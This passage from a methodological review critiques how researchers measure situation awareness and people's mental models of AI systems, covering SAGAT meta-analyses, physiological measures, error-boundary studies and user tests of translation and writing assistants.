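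To measure the effect of filtering, Bakdash and colleagues collected all 241 correlations reported in 38 of Endsley's 46 papers on performance. Only 117 were significant in the expected direction. The average correlation was 0.29 across all 241, compared with 0.46 after filtering.

Filtering also removes results that contradict the theory. In the study by Durso and colleagues, for example, controllers who knew more about the present left more work undone. Endsley's rules would exclude that result, while a significant result for the future would give the paper a score of 1.

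Some of the results reported as significant should not have been. Ten of the 38 papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One reported a correlation of 0.32 as significant because it treated 54 data points from 10 participants as independent. With 10 independent data points, the correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be significant.

Even 0.29 may be too high. Fourteen papers mentioned 139 further correlations in total without giving their values, often noting only that they were not significant. Bakdash and colleagues could not include these, or any studies that researchers had not published because the results were null.

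Bakdash and colleagues did not analyse sensitivity in detail, but they note that Endsley scored it in the same way, so a single expected difference was enough to count as evidence of sensitivity. This casts doubt on the rise from 85.5% to 94%. Studies that analyse each query separately, as Endsley recommends, run more tests and so have more chances to find a difference. A researcher who compared two equally good displays on ten independent queries would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Larger studies also detect more differences with any measure. Endsley may still be right that adding up all the answers hides real differences, but the sensitivity figures can't show how much of the rise is due to this.

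### How strongly SA goes with performance

In 2022, Bakdash and five colleagues published their own meta-analysis, *The validity of situation awareness for performance*. They ran a new literature search and included every correlation they could find for ten measures of SA. The table compares the three results. The plausible range is where an individual result could be expected to fall.

| Analysis | What it counted | Average r | Share of variation | Plausible range |
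|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley | Only correlations that were significant or close to it | 0.46 | 21% | Not given |
| Bakdash and colleagues, 2020 | All 241 correlations in 38 of the same papers | 0.29 | 8% | −0.19 to 0.66 |
| Bakdash and others, 2022 | 678 correlations from 77 papers | 0.26 | 7% | −0.15 to 0.60 |

The range of results matters more than the average. In some studies, people with better situation awareness (SA) scores perform much better, and in others no better or even slightly worse. Bakdash's group concluded that improving SA may not meaningfully improve performance, and that researchers may need to revise the major theories of SA.

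An average of 0.26 is compatible with Endsley's theory, which treats SA as one of several influences on performance. It is a bigger problem for companies and researchers who use SA as a substitute for performance, for example by choosing the display with the higher SAGAT score. Operators may not perform better with that display, so these companies and researchers should measure performance too.

Endsley and Sasangohar replied in 2025, in an article defending human factors research against two critics who had cited Bakdash. They argue, reasonably, that Bakdash ignored which aspects of SA should be related to which aspects of performance. A driver who knows the distance to the car in front should brake sooner, but there is no reason to expect this driver to stay nearer the middle of the lane. Including many unrelated pairs would lower the average correlation, so the correlation for related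 pairs could be higher than 0.29.

However, this doesn't justify the figure of 0.46, which Endsley and Sasangohar simply repeat. Endsley treated a correlation as relevant if it was significant, rather than choosing the relevant pairs based on the task. This guarantees a high average whether or not the pairs belong together. The obvious solution is to choose the relevant pairs without seeing the results, then average all their correlations, including those that aren't significant.

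A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. It found a moderate positive relationship between SA and performance, which seems closer to Bakdash's figures than to Endsley's. Of the seven possible influences on SA it examined, task type had the strongest association. A score of 70% in a flight simulator may therefore mean something quite different from 70% in a control room, particularly if the questions differed.

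### Why the 2026 meta-review still recommends SAGAT

Moens and colleagues published the broadest assessment in January 2026. They examined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies, and sorted the 38 tools into questions about the situation, self-ratings, observer ratings, and physiological measures. They recommend SAGAT as the current best practice, largely because it has the most evidence in its favour. It also fits Endsley's definition of SA best.

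They have reservations about this evidence because all the support for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. They find it reassuring that those reviews include more than 200 studies by many different researchers, which protects against biased experiments. But the reviews could still count those experiments in a biased way, which was Bakdash's complaint. Researchers also tend to judge other tools by whether they agree with SAGAT, so a tool that measured some aspect of SA better could look worse.

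There is no good reason to choose SAGAT over SPAM for predicting performance. Moens and colleagues describe SAGAT as the better predictor, but Endsley found them equally good, with average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM and overlapping margins of error. Both averages also leave out some correlations. When Bakdash and colleagues restored them, SPAM's average changed less than SAGAT's. The reasons to prefer SAGAT are its sensitivity and the studies in which SPAM interfered with people's tasks.

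It is also less certain than Endsley suggests that SAGAT's freezes are harmless. Studies of performance, like her earlier experiment on fighter pilots, can miss small effects and changes in what people know. The reviews in the meta-review disagree about whether SAGAT is intrusive, partly because some looked at whether it affects performance and others at whether its questions alter SA itself.

Reliability has received little attention. One of the reviews looked for evidence of reliability in five SAGAT studies and found only low-quality evidence, in two of them. In a study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.72; the usual minimum is 0.70. The reviews report no reliability figures for SPAM or SART.

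A low alpha is not necessarily a serious problem for SAGAT, because alpha assumes that all of the questions measure the same thing, and SAGAT is designed to cover different things. A pilot can know the altitude but not how much fuel is left. But if SAGAT scores are mostly noise, they can't correlate strongly with anything. Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. If tests of SA had a reliability of 0.5 and the measures of performance were perfectly reliable, an observed correlation of 0.29 would imply a true correlation of about 0.41. Unreliable tests could therefore be one reason why the pooled correlations are so low, but nobody knows how reliable most of these tests are.

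The results for self-ratings are easier to interpret. Most studies found no significant correlation between SART, a self-rating, and the query-based measures SAGAT and SPAM, though a few found moderate correlations. Self-ratings do correlate with confidence and workload. This evidence also comes from a review by Endsley, but it fits what Carney and colleagues found in new owners of adaptive cruise control, whose confidence rose much more clearly than their scores.

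Confidence can still be worth measuring. A driver who knows they have lost track of the traffic will probably look around before changing lanes, but one who is wrongly confident may not. A researcher needs both a self-rating and a test with right and wrong answers to identify the wrongly confident driver.

Ratings by trained observers are common in healthcare, where they often form part of a wider assessment of skills such as teamwork and communication. In one study of 14 people in the infantry, observers' ratings of SA agreed with SAGAT scores. Overall, the evidence on whether observer ratings predict performance is inconsistent. Observers also tend to agree with one another less about SA than about other skills. This is unsurprising, because they can hear a surgeon giving instructions but have to guess what the surgeon has understood.

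### Signals from the eyes and brain

Because nobody can safely freeze a real road or operating theatre, researchers have tried to infer SA from bodily signals instead.

| Method | What it records | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Where people look and for how long, blinks, and pupil size | Mainly perception (Level 1) |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain, through electrodes on the scalp | How engaged a person is, and possibly comprehension and projection |
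| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain | How hard parts of the brain are working |
| Heart monitoring | Heart rate and how much it varies | Effort and stress, which may change along with SA |

None of these methods shows what a person believes. A driver who wrongly expects the car to brake for a stopped vehicle might produce the same signals as one who knows it won't.

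In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed studies that compared signals like these with direct measures such as SAGAT. The reviews that Moens and colleagues cover include ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it. Four of the ten found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. This count has the same weakness as Endsley's scoring. If each study had tested ten independent eye measures unrelated to SA, about four in ten studies would have found a significant correlation by chance.

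The results for EEG look better, but the reviews include only three EEG studies, all of which found a positive correlation with direct tests of SA. In two of three studies, people with higher SAGAT scores had faster heart rates, though they may just have been working harder.

Workload is a confound for all of these methods. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their SA fell by about 20% as workload rose. A sensor that detected only workload would seem to predict SA fairly well in a task like this, but it would fail when people had little to do and had stopped paying attention.

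Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tried to separate the two. Participants did simplified flying tasks at three levels of difficulty and also spent time only monitoring while automation did the work. The researchers measured SA with SAGAT and asked participants to rate their workload. They had EEG recordings for 29 people and fNIRS for 24.

An EEG index of engagement predicted SAGAT scores after the researchers controlled for workload, difficulty, performance and differences between people. This is the best evidence so far that EEG can detect something about SA beyond workload, although the researchers could control only for self-reported workload. The fNIRS signals did not correlate with SA but did predict performance.

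SAGAT scores were about half as high during monitoring as during active work. This supports the idea that people lose awareness when they watch automation instead of doing the task, at least in a simple laboratory task. The difference may also explain part of the EEG result. An engagement index could predict SA because people are less engaged when they are watching, even if it doesn't reflect how much a fully engaged person knows.

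EEG distinguished monitoring from active work with 76% accuracy, but how good that is depends on how much of the data came from each. If the four conditions contributed equally, three quarters of the data would come from active work, and a program that always guessed "active" would be right 75% of the time.

Smith and colleagues used a version of the same flying tasks and recorded six kinds of signal. Their first method put all the signals into a single model, which did no better than guessing the average for comprehension. They had more success when they made a separate prediction from each sensor and then combined the predictions. The table gives Q², their measure of accuracy on new data:

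| Method | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Six separate predictions, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking only, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

EEG and eye tracking were the most useful sensors, so researchers may be able to do without most of the others. But Smith and colleagues chose this pair after seeing how each sensor performed on the same data, so the 0.48 probably overstates how well the pair works.

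To test whether their models predicted SA scores better than chance, Smith and colleagues shuffled the scores among the signals and repeated the analysis 50 times. None of the shuffled versions predicted as well as the real one. The signals therefore contained information about the scores, but they may not have reflected changes in what people knew. Every participant appeared in both the training and test data, so a model could do fairly well by learning which signal patterns belong to people who usually score highly. Shuffling would also break that link, so the test can't rule out this explanation.

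The scores also overlapped because each was an average over three successive trials. The scores for trials 5 and 6, for example, had two trials in common, so a model trained on the score for trial 6 and tested on the score for trial 5 was tested partly on data used to train it. Smith and colleagues partly guarded against this when selecting a model by checking how well it predicted the scores of people whose data had not been used to train it. But the Q² figures in the table don't come from that check.

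Smith and colleagues suggest that a car or aircraft could eventually use such predictions to give an operator more help, or to hand back some of the work when awareness falls. They accept that the predictions may not yet be accurate enough, and that nobody knows how accurate they would have to be. A stricter test would be to train a model on one group of operators and use it to predict the SAGAT scores of another.

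## Mental models and situation awareness applied to AI advice, 2012 to 2026

A researcher can check a pilot's answer about an autopilot mode against the rule that the engineers wrote. Many AI systems, such as music recommenders and programs that identify high-risk patients, learn from data instead of following written rules, and often even their developers cannot predict how they will treat a new case. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a right answer before they test a user's mental model of such a system.

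Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that older decision aids mostly encoded what experts already knew, so users could follow them with their ordinary knowledge of the subject. Users of neural networks, which learn patterns from data and whose logic is hidden from users, need two further mental models, one of how the system processes information and one of where its strengths and their own complement each other. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the flight management systems that surprised the pilots Sarter and Woods studied followed explicit rules. But an instructor could have taught those pilots the rules, whereas a user of a neural network has to learn from its behaviour or from an explanation that someone has designed.

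### Explaining a music recommender

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested whether ordinary people could learn how a recommender works, and whether knowing this helped them. They built an internet radio service called AuPair. The user names an artist, and the service looks for similar ones, partly by comparing the words people use to describe their music. The user can then rate songs, complain that one is too mellow, or tell the station to prefer or avoid certain words. Someone who understands the system would choose "Merseybeat" over a common word like "oldies", because distinctive words guide its choices better.

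All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. Thirty of them, chosen at random, spent another 15 minutes learning how AuPair determines similarity and where its information comes from. Everyone then used AuPair for five days.

At the start and end, participants answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve some aim, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. Each right answer scored +1 and each wrong one −1. The researchers multiplied each score by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, based on how many options the person could rule out, and added up the results. Totals could range from −24 to +24.

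People who differ in important ways can get the same score on a measure like this. Someone who answers all six questions correctly with the lowest confidence gets a 6. So does someone who answers three correctly with a confidence of 4 and three incorrectly with a confidence of 2 (12 − 6). This didn't matter much in this study, because the results were nearly identical when the researchers ignored confidence.

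People who had the extra lesson scored higher, both immediately and five days later. Neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days, so using AuPair did not teach people much by itself. But the people without the extra lesson became more certain that they understood the system. Their average certainty rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the other group's 5.3.

It is less clear that understanding AuPair helped anyone. There is no correct playlist, so Kulesza and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort. People whose scores improved most during the five days were more likely to say the effort was worthwhile, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation. Final scores did not predict satisfaction, and the group with the extra lesson was not significantly more satisfied than the group without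 it.

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that improving one's mental model makes the system easier to adjust. However, improvement is hard to interpret because people who scored low on the first day had the most room to improve. The researchers randomly assigned only the lesson, which raised knowledge without clearly raising satisfaction. Some people also disliked their playlists because AuPair's library lacked the music they wanted, which better understanding would not fix.

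### The error boundary

Someone who takes advice from an AI system may need to know only when to believe it, not how it works. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". They define it as a function f that takes a case x and the AI's output h(x), and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it isn't. The user's mental model, m, also labels each case true or false, but it can use only the features the user can see. When m and f differ, the user either accepts bad advice or overrides good advice.

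Suppose an AI system recommends which patients need extra care after leaving hospital, and it makes mistakes about all young patients with low blood pressure but no others. The boundary between its mistakes and its correct answers is simple, because a doctor can describe it with one combination of two facts. It would be more complex if the system also made mistakes about old patients with high blood pressure. The boundary is also consistent, because those two facts separate every mistake from every correct answer. It would be less consistent if the system were right about one in ten of the young patients with low blood pressure. Mistakes can also look random to a doctor because they depend on information only the AI system has.

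Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how these properties affect learning. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks, watched objects pass along an assembly line. An AI called Marvin classified each object as defective or not. Workers could accept its answer or press a button that computed the right one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and could earn much only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

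One worker, for example, learned in stages that Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker started overriding Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers about small blue ones. The worker eventually learned to override those too, then made a mistake on another small red circle. After that, the worker overrode Marvin on all small circles, whatever their colour.

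On average, workers earned more when Marvin's mistakes fell into one combination, such as red squares, than when they fell into two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible explanations to consider. But when there was only one combination, workers did better if it contained more conditions, because the mistakes were then more specific. Bansal and colleagues define a boundary with more conditions as more complex, so their advice to build systems with simple error boundaries needs qualifying. Their results support building systems with few separate kinds of mistake, each narrow.

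Workers' improvement also depended on how consistent Marvin's errors were. In some versions of the game, Marvin was always right outside the problem group and wrong about 70%, 85% or all of the objects inside it. Workers' decisions improved with practice in all of these versions. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the group and 15% of those outside it. Workers hardly improved in that version, and only about half of them chose the best action even late in the game.

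Some of those workers may have known where Marvin fails and still been cautious. If Marvin is always right outside the problem group, accepting its answer there earns 4 cents. If it is wrong 15% of the time there, accepting earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent and risks losing 16. Even someone who knew the boundary perfectly might prefer to press the button, so a wrong decision in this game doesn't always show a wrong mental model.

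The results probably also make learning look easier than it is. Bansal and colleagues excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, but some of those excluded may have tried and failed.

People can sometimes do more than accept or override an AI's advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people commanded troops in a computer game with an AI's help. The researchers had sabotaged the AI so that it stopped attacking in particular situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the fault were better at choosing when to use the AI. They could also keep using the AI and avoid the fault, for example by luring enemies out of that corner. A test that scored only whether players switched the AI off at the right time would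 not measure this skill.

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper for the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that few earlier studies compared how different patterns of AI errors affect the people working with the system. Two systems that are both 90% accurate can be very different to work with, and a buyer can't tell from the accuracy figure which one users will find easier to correct.

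### When an update moves the errors

A developer can also make a user's mental model wrong by improving the system. Take Marvin's payoffs again, with invented numbers:

1. The old version is right about 80 of 100 objects. A worker has learned exactly which 20 to override, and earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents.
2. The new version is right about 90 objects, but 8 of its 10 mistakes are about objects that the old version got right.
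3. The worker carries on as before, accepting 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. This earns 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents.

The system has become more accurate, but the worker's earnings have halved. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats this as a problem of compatibility between an update and what users expect. One measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right, which here is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Bansal and colleagues report that people in an earlier experiment of theirs performed worse after incompatible updates, even when the new version was more accurate.

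*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how well a system performs on particular groups of cases, so that users know when to override it and don't have to discover its error boundary by trial and error. This could help a doctor avoid many serious mistakes. But developers first have to find the weak spots themselves, and check them again after each update.

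### Testing what users understand

Researchers in explainable AI try to make AI systems understandable, for example by showing which facts about a loan applicant most affected a decision. They have often evaluated their explanations without involving users. According to *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a technical evaluation might check whether an explanation matches what the system does. An explanation can pass that check without helping users understand the system.

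When researchers do test users, they mostly use three kinds of question. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these fact, simulation and articulation questions. The table gives examples for a system that assesses loan applications, and adds Bansal and colleagues' method.

| Test | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fact question | Does the system consider the applicant's age? | Whether the user can apply the fact |
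| Prediction (simulation) | Will it approve this applicant? | Why the user expects this answer |
| Free explanation (articulation) | How does it decide? | Knowledge the user can't put into words |
| Accept or override | Would you follow its advice here? | Whether the user is judging the system or the applicant |

Asking people to predict a system's advice tests something different from asking them whether to accept it. A bank employee might correctly predict that the system will reject an applicant without knowing whether the rejection is a mistake. Prediction scores also need a baseline, because someone who always predicts rejection will score well if the system rejects most applicants.

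A correct prediction can also come from a wrong belief. Suppose an AI system diagnoses diabetes from blood sugar, but a user thinks it uses weight. The user will predict the system's diagnosis correctly whenever heavy patients have high blood sugar and light patients don't. To expose the mistake, a researcher has to test the user on light patients with high blood sugar or heavy patients with normal blood sugar.

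Schrills and Franke (2020) make the related objection in *How to Answer Why* that the number of correct predictions doesn't show which part of a user's mental model is wrong. The user may have left out something the system considers, included something it ignores, or connected the right things in the wrong way. Schrills and Franke propose showing people the decisions of a mock AI system whose rules the researchers have written, then asking them to reconstruct those rules from menus. For example, a user might choose "if blood sugar is above a certain level" and "the patient is tired", then say whether this combination makes a diabetes diagnosis more or less likely. The researchers can then count missing, unnecessary and wrongly connected elements separately.

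This would identify mistakes much more precisely than a total score, but Schrills and Franke did not report a trial of it. The menus also show people possibilities they might not have thought of. The method works best with artificial systems, since researchers rarely have a complete set of rules for a neural network. For a real system, researchers can still compare users' predictions with its outputs.

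Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and colleagues proposed a wider set of measures in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Researchers would check the quality of an explanation against a list of criteria, and users would rate how satisfying it was. Other measures would cover the user's mental model, curiosity and trust, and how well the user and the AI system perform together. Measuring these separately is useful because people may like an explanation that teaches them nothing, or learn from one without making better decisions.

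Hoffman and colleagues suggested several tasks besides prediction for measuring mental models. In one, users pick the description of the system that is closest to their own view. This is quick but fails if their view is not among the options. In another, users look for what is wrong with an explanation. This can reveal detailed knowledge, but telling people that something is wrong makes them more suspicious than usual. Mueller and colleagues warn that experiments often require users to work out explanations for themselves without the researchers realising it, and that this may improve the users' mental models.

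### A test with seventy people

Verheyden and colleagues combined the three kinds of question in a study of the FairAware dashboard. The dashboard uses four measures of fairness and an overall score to show whether a program that suggests job vacancies treats groups of people differently. The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers.

The researchers wrote nine questions. Free explanations accounted for 48% of the marks, predictions for 36% and facts for 16%. The researchers relied mainly on open-ended questions because people can guess a multiple-choice answer or recognise one they could not have produced. Two researchers independently marked a tenth of the open answers and agreed reasonably well, so one of them marked the rest.

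The median score was 40% before people used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. People's ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with their scores (0.26), but more strongly with their existing familiarity with measures of fairness (0.51). Those who felt overwhelmed also rated their understanding lower, though they didn't score significantly worse. A company that chose people to check its hiring software by asking who felt confident would therefore mostly select those already familiar with fairness measures.

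Free explanations can understate what participants know. One participant lost marks for hesitating, despite giving otherwise insightful answers. Another explained a choice with "because it is very clear", which might reflect ignorance or just a lack of effort, but a marker has to treat either as missing knowledge.

In one task, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that the program disadvantaged most. Participants' test scores did not predict success, but time spent on the task did. This is weak evidence against the test, because the dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst, so people could find the answer without understanding the measures. Half of those who failed gave unclear answers, typically naming a characteristic, such as gender, instead of a group, such as women. Asking participants to decide which measure of fairness a company should use would better show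 whether understanding matters, and Verheyden and colleagues suggest studying harder tasks of this kind.

Mental models can also be inferred from what people do. Villareale and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, argue that interviews and surveys interrupt people, and that thinking aloud misses beliefs they aren't conscious of. They studied a party game in which players try to make a smart speaker say a given word without saying it themselves. To get it to say "flying", one player asked how a bird travels. After some failures, players began wording their questions like web searches. This change showed when they had begun to suspect that the speaker picked out keywords rather than understanding whole sentences.

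This works because each question in the game is meant to get a particular response. Ordinary behaviour is more ambiguous: people may hover over an item to read more because they are curious or because they are lost. Verheyden and colleagues recorded clicks, page visits and how often people hovered, and none of these predicted understanding.

### Endsley's levels in AI design

Other researchers applied Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to AI. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a model of "agent transparency" that sets out what a robot or software agent should show its operator. In 2020, Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT used the same levels to classify explanations.

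| Level | What the display shows (Chen and colleagues) | What the explanation covers (Sanneman and Shah) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | The agent's goals, plans and current actions | What the AI system did or decided |
| 2. Comprehension | The agent's reasoning | Why it did so |
| 3. Projection | What the agent expects to happen, and how uncertain this is | What it will do next, or would do in other circumstances |

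Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the transparency model in an experiment published in 2016. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. Each participant used three displays. One showed only Level 1 information, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third added both its reasoning and its predictions.

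Participants made better decisions as the display gave more information, and they didn't take longer or report a higher workload. They also trusted the agent more and found the system easier to use. The experiment therefore supports showing more of an agent's reasoning, but it doesn't establish that better situation awareness is why this works, because Mercado and colleagues didn't measure awareness. More trust is not necessarily an improvement when an agent is wrong so often. The decisions matter more, because they show whether people rejected the bad plans.

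Sanneman and Shah's framework includes a test of situation awareness. A researcher first analyses the user's goals, as Endsley and Rodgers did with air traffic controllers, to find out what the user needs to know about the AI system. The researcher then designs explanations to supply this information and tests them by stopping the task and asking the user questions, as in SAGAT. For a delivery robot, the questions might be which route it has chosen, why it avoided the shorter one, and what it would do if a door were closed.

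This approach has the advantage of starting from what users need rather than what is easy to explain. It also separates explanations that tell people what happened from those that help them predict what comes next. But the question about the closed door is partly about how the robot plans its routes in general. A user could answer it from that knowledge alone, so a correct answer doesn't show that the explanation on the screen helped. To find that out, researchers would have to compare users who had seen the explanation with users who hadn't.

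In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley distinguishes transparency from explainability. She argues that transparency supports situation awareness by helping people understand what an AI system is currently doing, while explainability helps them build a lasting mental model by giving the reasons for its past actions and recommendations. A researcher could test transparency by freezing the task, but should test an explanation again later, on new cases and with the explanation hidden.

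According to Holstein and Satzger, Endsley also argues that people and AI systems need shared mental models, including an understanding of each other's capabilities. There is still no settled way to measure these models. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) reviewed the theory and found it unclear how they form between people and AI agents and how researchers should quantify them. In human teams, researchers usually measure how similar members' mental models are, but this could be misleading when one member is an AI system. Holstein and Satzger warn that if people's thinking comes to match the AI system's, they may rely on it too much and stop contributing anything different. For example, a doctor who has picked up a system's blind spot will agree with it but can no longer catch the mistake. It would make more sense to measure whether the doctor and the system have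 compatible information about which of them is better at which cases.

### What 88 studies measured

In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) systematically reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI. They recorded how each study defined and elicited mental models and what kind of AI system it involved.

They found that the studies had two aims. Some evaluated how well people understood a particular system, as Kulesza and colleagues did with AuPair. Others explored what people believed about a class of systems. Beliefs about a class are harder to mark right or wrong, because systems in the same class can behave differently. Carney and colleagues faced this problem when they wrote one questionnaire for owners of many makes of car.

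The studies also went beyond the usual distinction between knowing how a system behaves and knowing how it works inside. Some looked at the analogies people use for AI, or at how far they think of it as human. Such beliefs are hard to score as right or wrong. A player in Villareale and Zhu's study complained that the smart speaker was "just really bad at understanding me". This may be a poor description of the software, but it could still lead a player to ask simpler questions. To learn whether the belief is useful, a researcher has to look at what the player does next.

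The third finding is that researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of their own field than on any theory of mental models, especially in research on predictive and explainable AI and on automated or driver-assistance vehicles. Of the findings, this one most complicates comparing results. Suppose drivers score 70% on a questionnaire about their cars, and doctors correctly predict 50% of a diagnostic system's outputs. Drivers might understand their cars better, or the questionnaire might just be easier. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that the choice of method could change the apparent link between shared mental models and teamwork. Researchers could determine how much the method affects results for a given system by having the same users take several kinds of test, as Durso and colleagues did for situation awareness.

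Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy offer nine guidelines to help researchers choose their methods more deliberately and make their results easier to compare. The guidelines would help with interpretation but would not make the scores themselves comparable. Verheyden and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire because they found no validated one for measures of fairness, and they caution against comparing its scores with those from other questionnaires.

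The proposal for a workshop planned at a 2027 conference on intelligent user interfaces also addresses the problem of comparison. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, sort the methods into four groups: questions from a researcher, explanations led by the participant, structured tests such as predictions, and objects such as drawings or sorted cards. Workshop participants will work in pairs, with one using a method of their choice to elicit the other's mental model of either an image generator or a coding agent.

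## Testing people who use language models and supervise agents, 2023 to 2026

Scoring a partner's mental model of a coding agent in that exercise requires a set of correct answers. These were easy to establish for Marvin, the AI in the assembly-line game, because it could only call an object defective or not. A language model can respond to one request in countless ways, and a translation good enough for reading a menu may be dangerous in a hospital. Companies also update these systems often, so a correct belief about one may be wrong a few months later.

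Testing people who supervise agents is harder still, because agents carry out long series of actions across files, applications and websites. SAGAT depends on freezing a simulation, but a researcher who pauses an agent cannot also pause the websites it is using or the people who have received its emails.

In their workshop proposal, Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a developer who assumes that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, which developers use to keep files out of a project's shared history. A developer who believes this may let the agent send sensitive data to an outside company. One true/false question could test the belief, but the right answer may depend on the agent, its version and its settings.

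### Accepting a translation or paying for a better one

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, made open-ended output easier to score by using it for a specific task. They recruited 45 people online and gave them 16 short passages in spoken French. For each passage, participants could play the French sentences and read an English translation by Whisper, a widely used speech translation system. A separate AI program used the English text to answer a multiple-choice question. Participants could accept each translated sentence or pay to replace it with a professional translation.

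The program answered all 16 questions correctly when it had professional translations, but got 11 wrong when it had only Whisper's. Participants therefore had to find the mistakes that mattered for the question, and could ignore wording that was only clumsy.

Participants earned 12 points if the program answered correctly, reduced by the share of sentences replaced. They lost six points for missing a critical error. In an invented example, a four-sentence passage describes a football match, the question is who won, and the third sentence of the translation is wrong about this.

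| Sentences the participant replaces | Points |
|---|---|
| Only the third | 12 × 3/4 = 9 |
| The third and one other | 12 × 2/4 = 6 |
| All four | 0 |
| None, or only the wrong ones | −6 |

If the translation contained no critical error, accepting all four sentences would earn the full 12 points.

A participant who suspects only the third sentence can guarantee 9 points by replacing it. Accepting it earns 12 points if it has no critical error and loses 6 if it has one. If the chance of a critical error is p, accepting earns an average of 12(1 − p) − 6p, or 12 − 18p, which is less than 9 whenever p is above one in six. A participant may therefore sensibly replace a sentence they think is probably fine, so replacing it doesn't show that they think it is wrong.

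Over the 16 passages, someone who accepted everything would score −6, and someone who replaced everything would score 0. A perfect score would be 159 if every passage had four sentences and at most one critical error. Participants averaged 45. They were much better than chance at finding the errors that mattered, but they missed many or lost points on sentences they didn't need.

Fluent French speakers averaged 57 points, intermediate speakers 41 and people with basic French 39. Fluent and intermediate speakers earned more per passage as they went on. People with basic French earned less, because they tended to pay for more sentences to avoid the penalty.

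Han and colleagues conclude that people who know more of the source language form better mental models of the system. But someone who understands French can tell that a translation is wrong without knowing how Whisper tends to fail. To separate knowledge of French from knowledge of the system, researchers could play the French before showing the translation and ask participants which sentences the system will get wrong. A participant with a good mental model should expect trouble with a rare name or a noisy recording.

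The researchers also compared two kinds of help. A third of the participants saw Whisper's transcript of the speech. Another third saw highlighting on the parts of the translation that a separate program had identified as wrong. The rest had no help. The table gives average total scores, and its last column gives the share of questions that the answering program got right.

| Help | Basic French | Intermediate | Fluent | Everyone | Questions right |
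|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 65% |
| Transcription | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68% |
| Highlighted errors | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70% |

Highlighting led to the most correct answers but the lowest scores, because participants often replaced whatever was highlighted. They could do this without learning anything about the system. The highlighting was also probably better than a real app could produce, because the program that generated it had a correct English version to work from.

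Transcriptions helped intermediate speakers by a statistically significant amount. Fluent speakers scored lower with transcriptions than without, perhaps because they listened less carefully. But each combination of language skill and help had only four to seven people, so one or two unusual participants could have changed the pattern.

Participants learned most easily from incomplete or unnatural sentences, and from errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. They had more trouble using the topic. Most passages with critical errors were about sport and most of the others were about science, but participants made little use of this pattern, although they knew the two topics. People who judge a translation by how natural it sounds will miss errors in fluent sentences, such as naming the wrong winner.

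### Teaching people how a writing assistant works

Han and colleagues' participants had to learn about the system by using it, but Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, taught people about a writing assistant before they used it. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools and gave them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. Whenever a participant pressed the tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers had it put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

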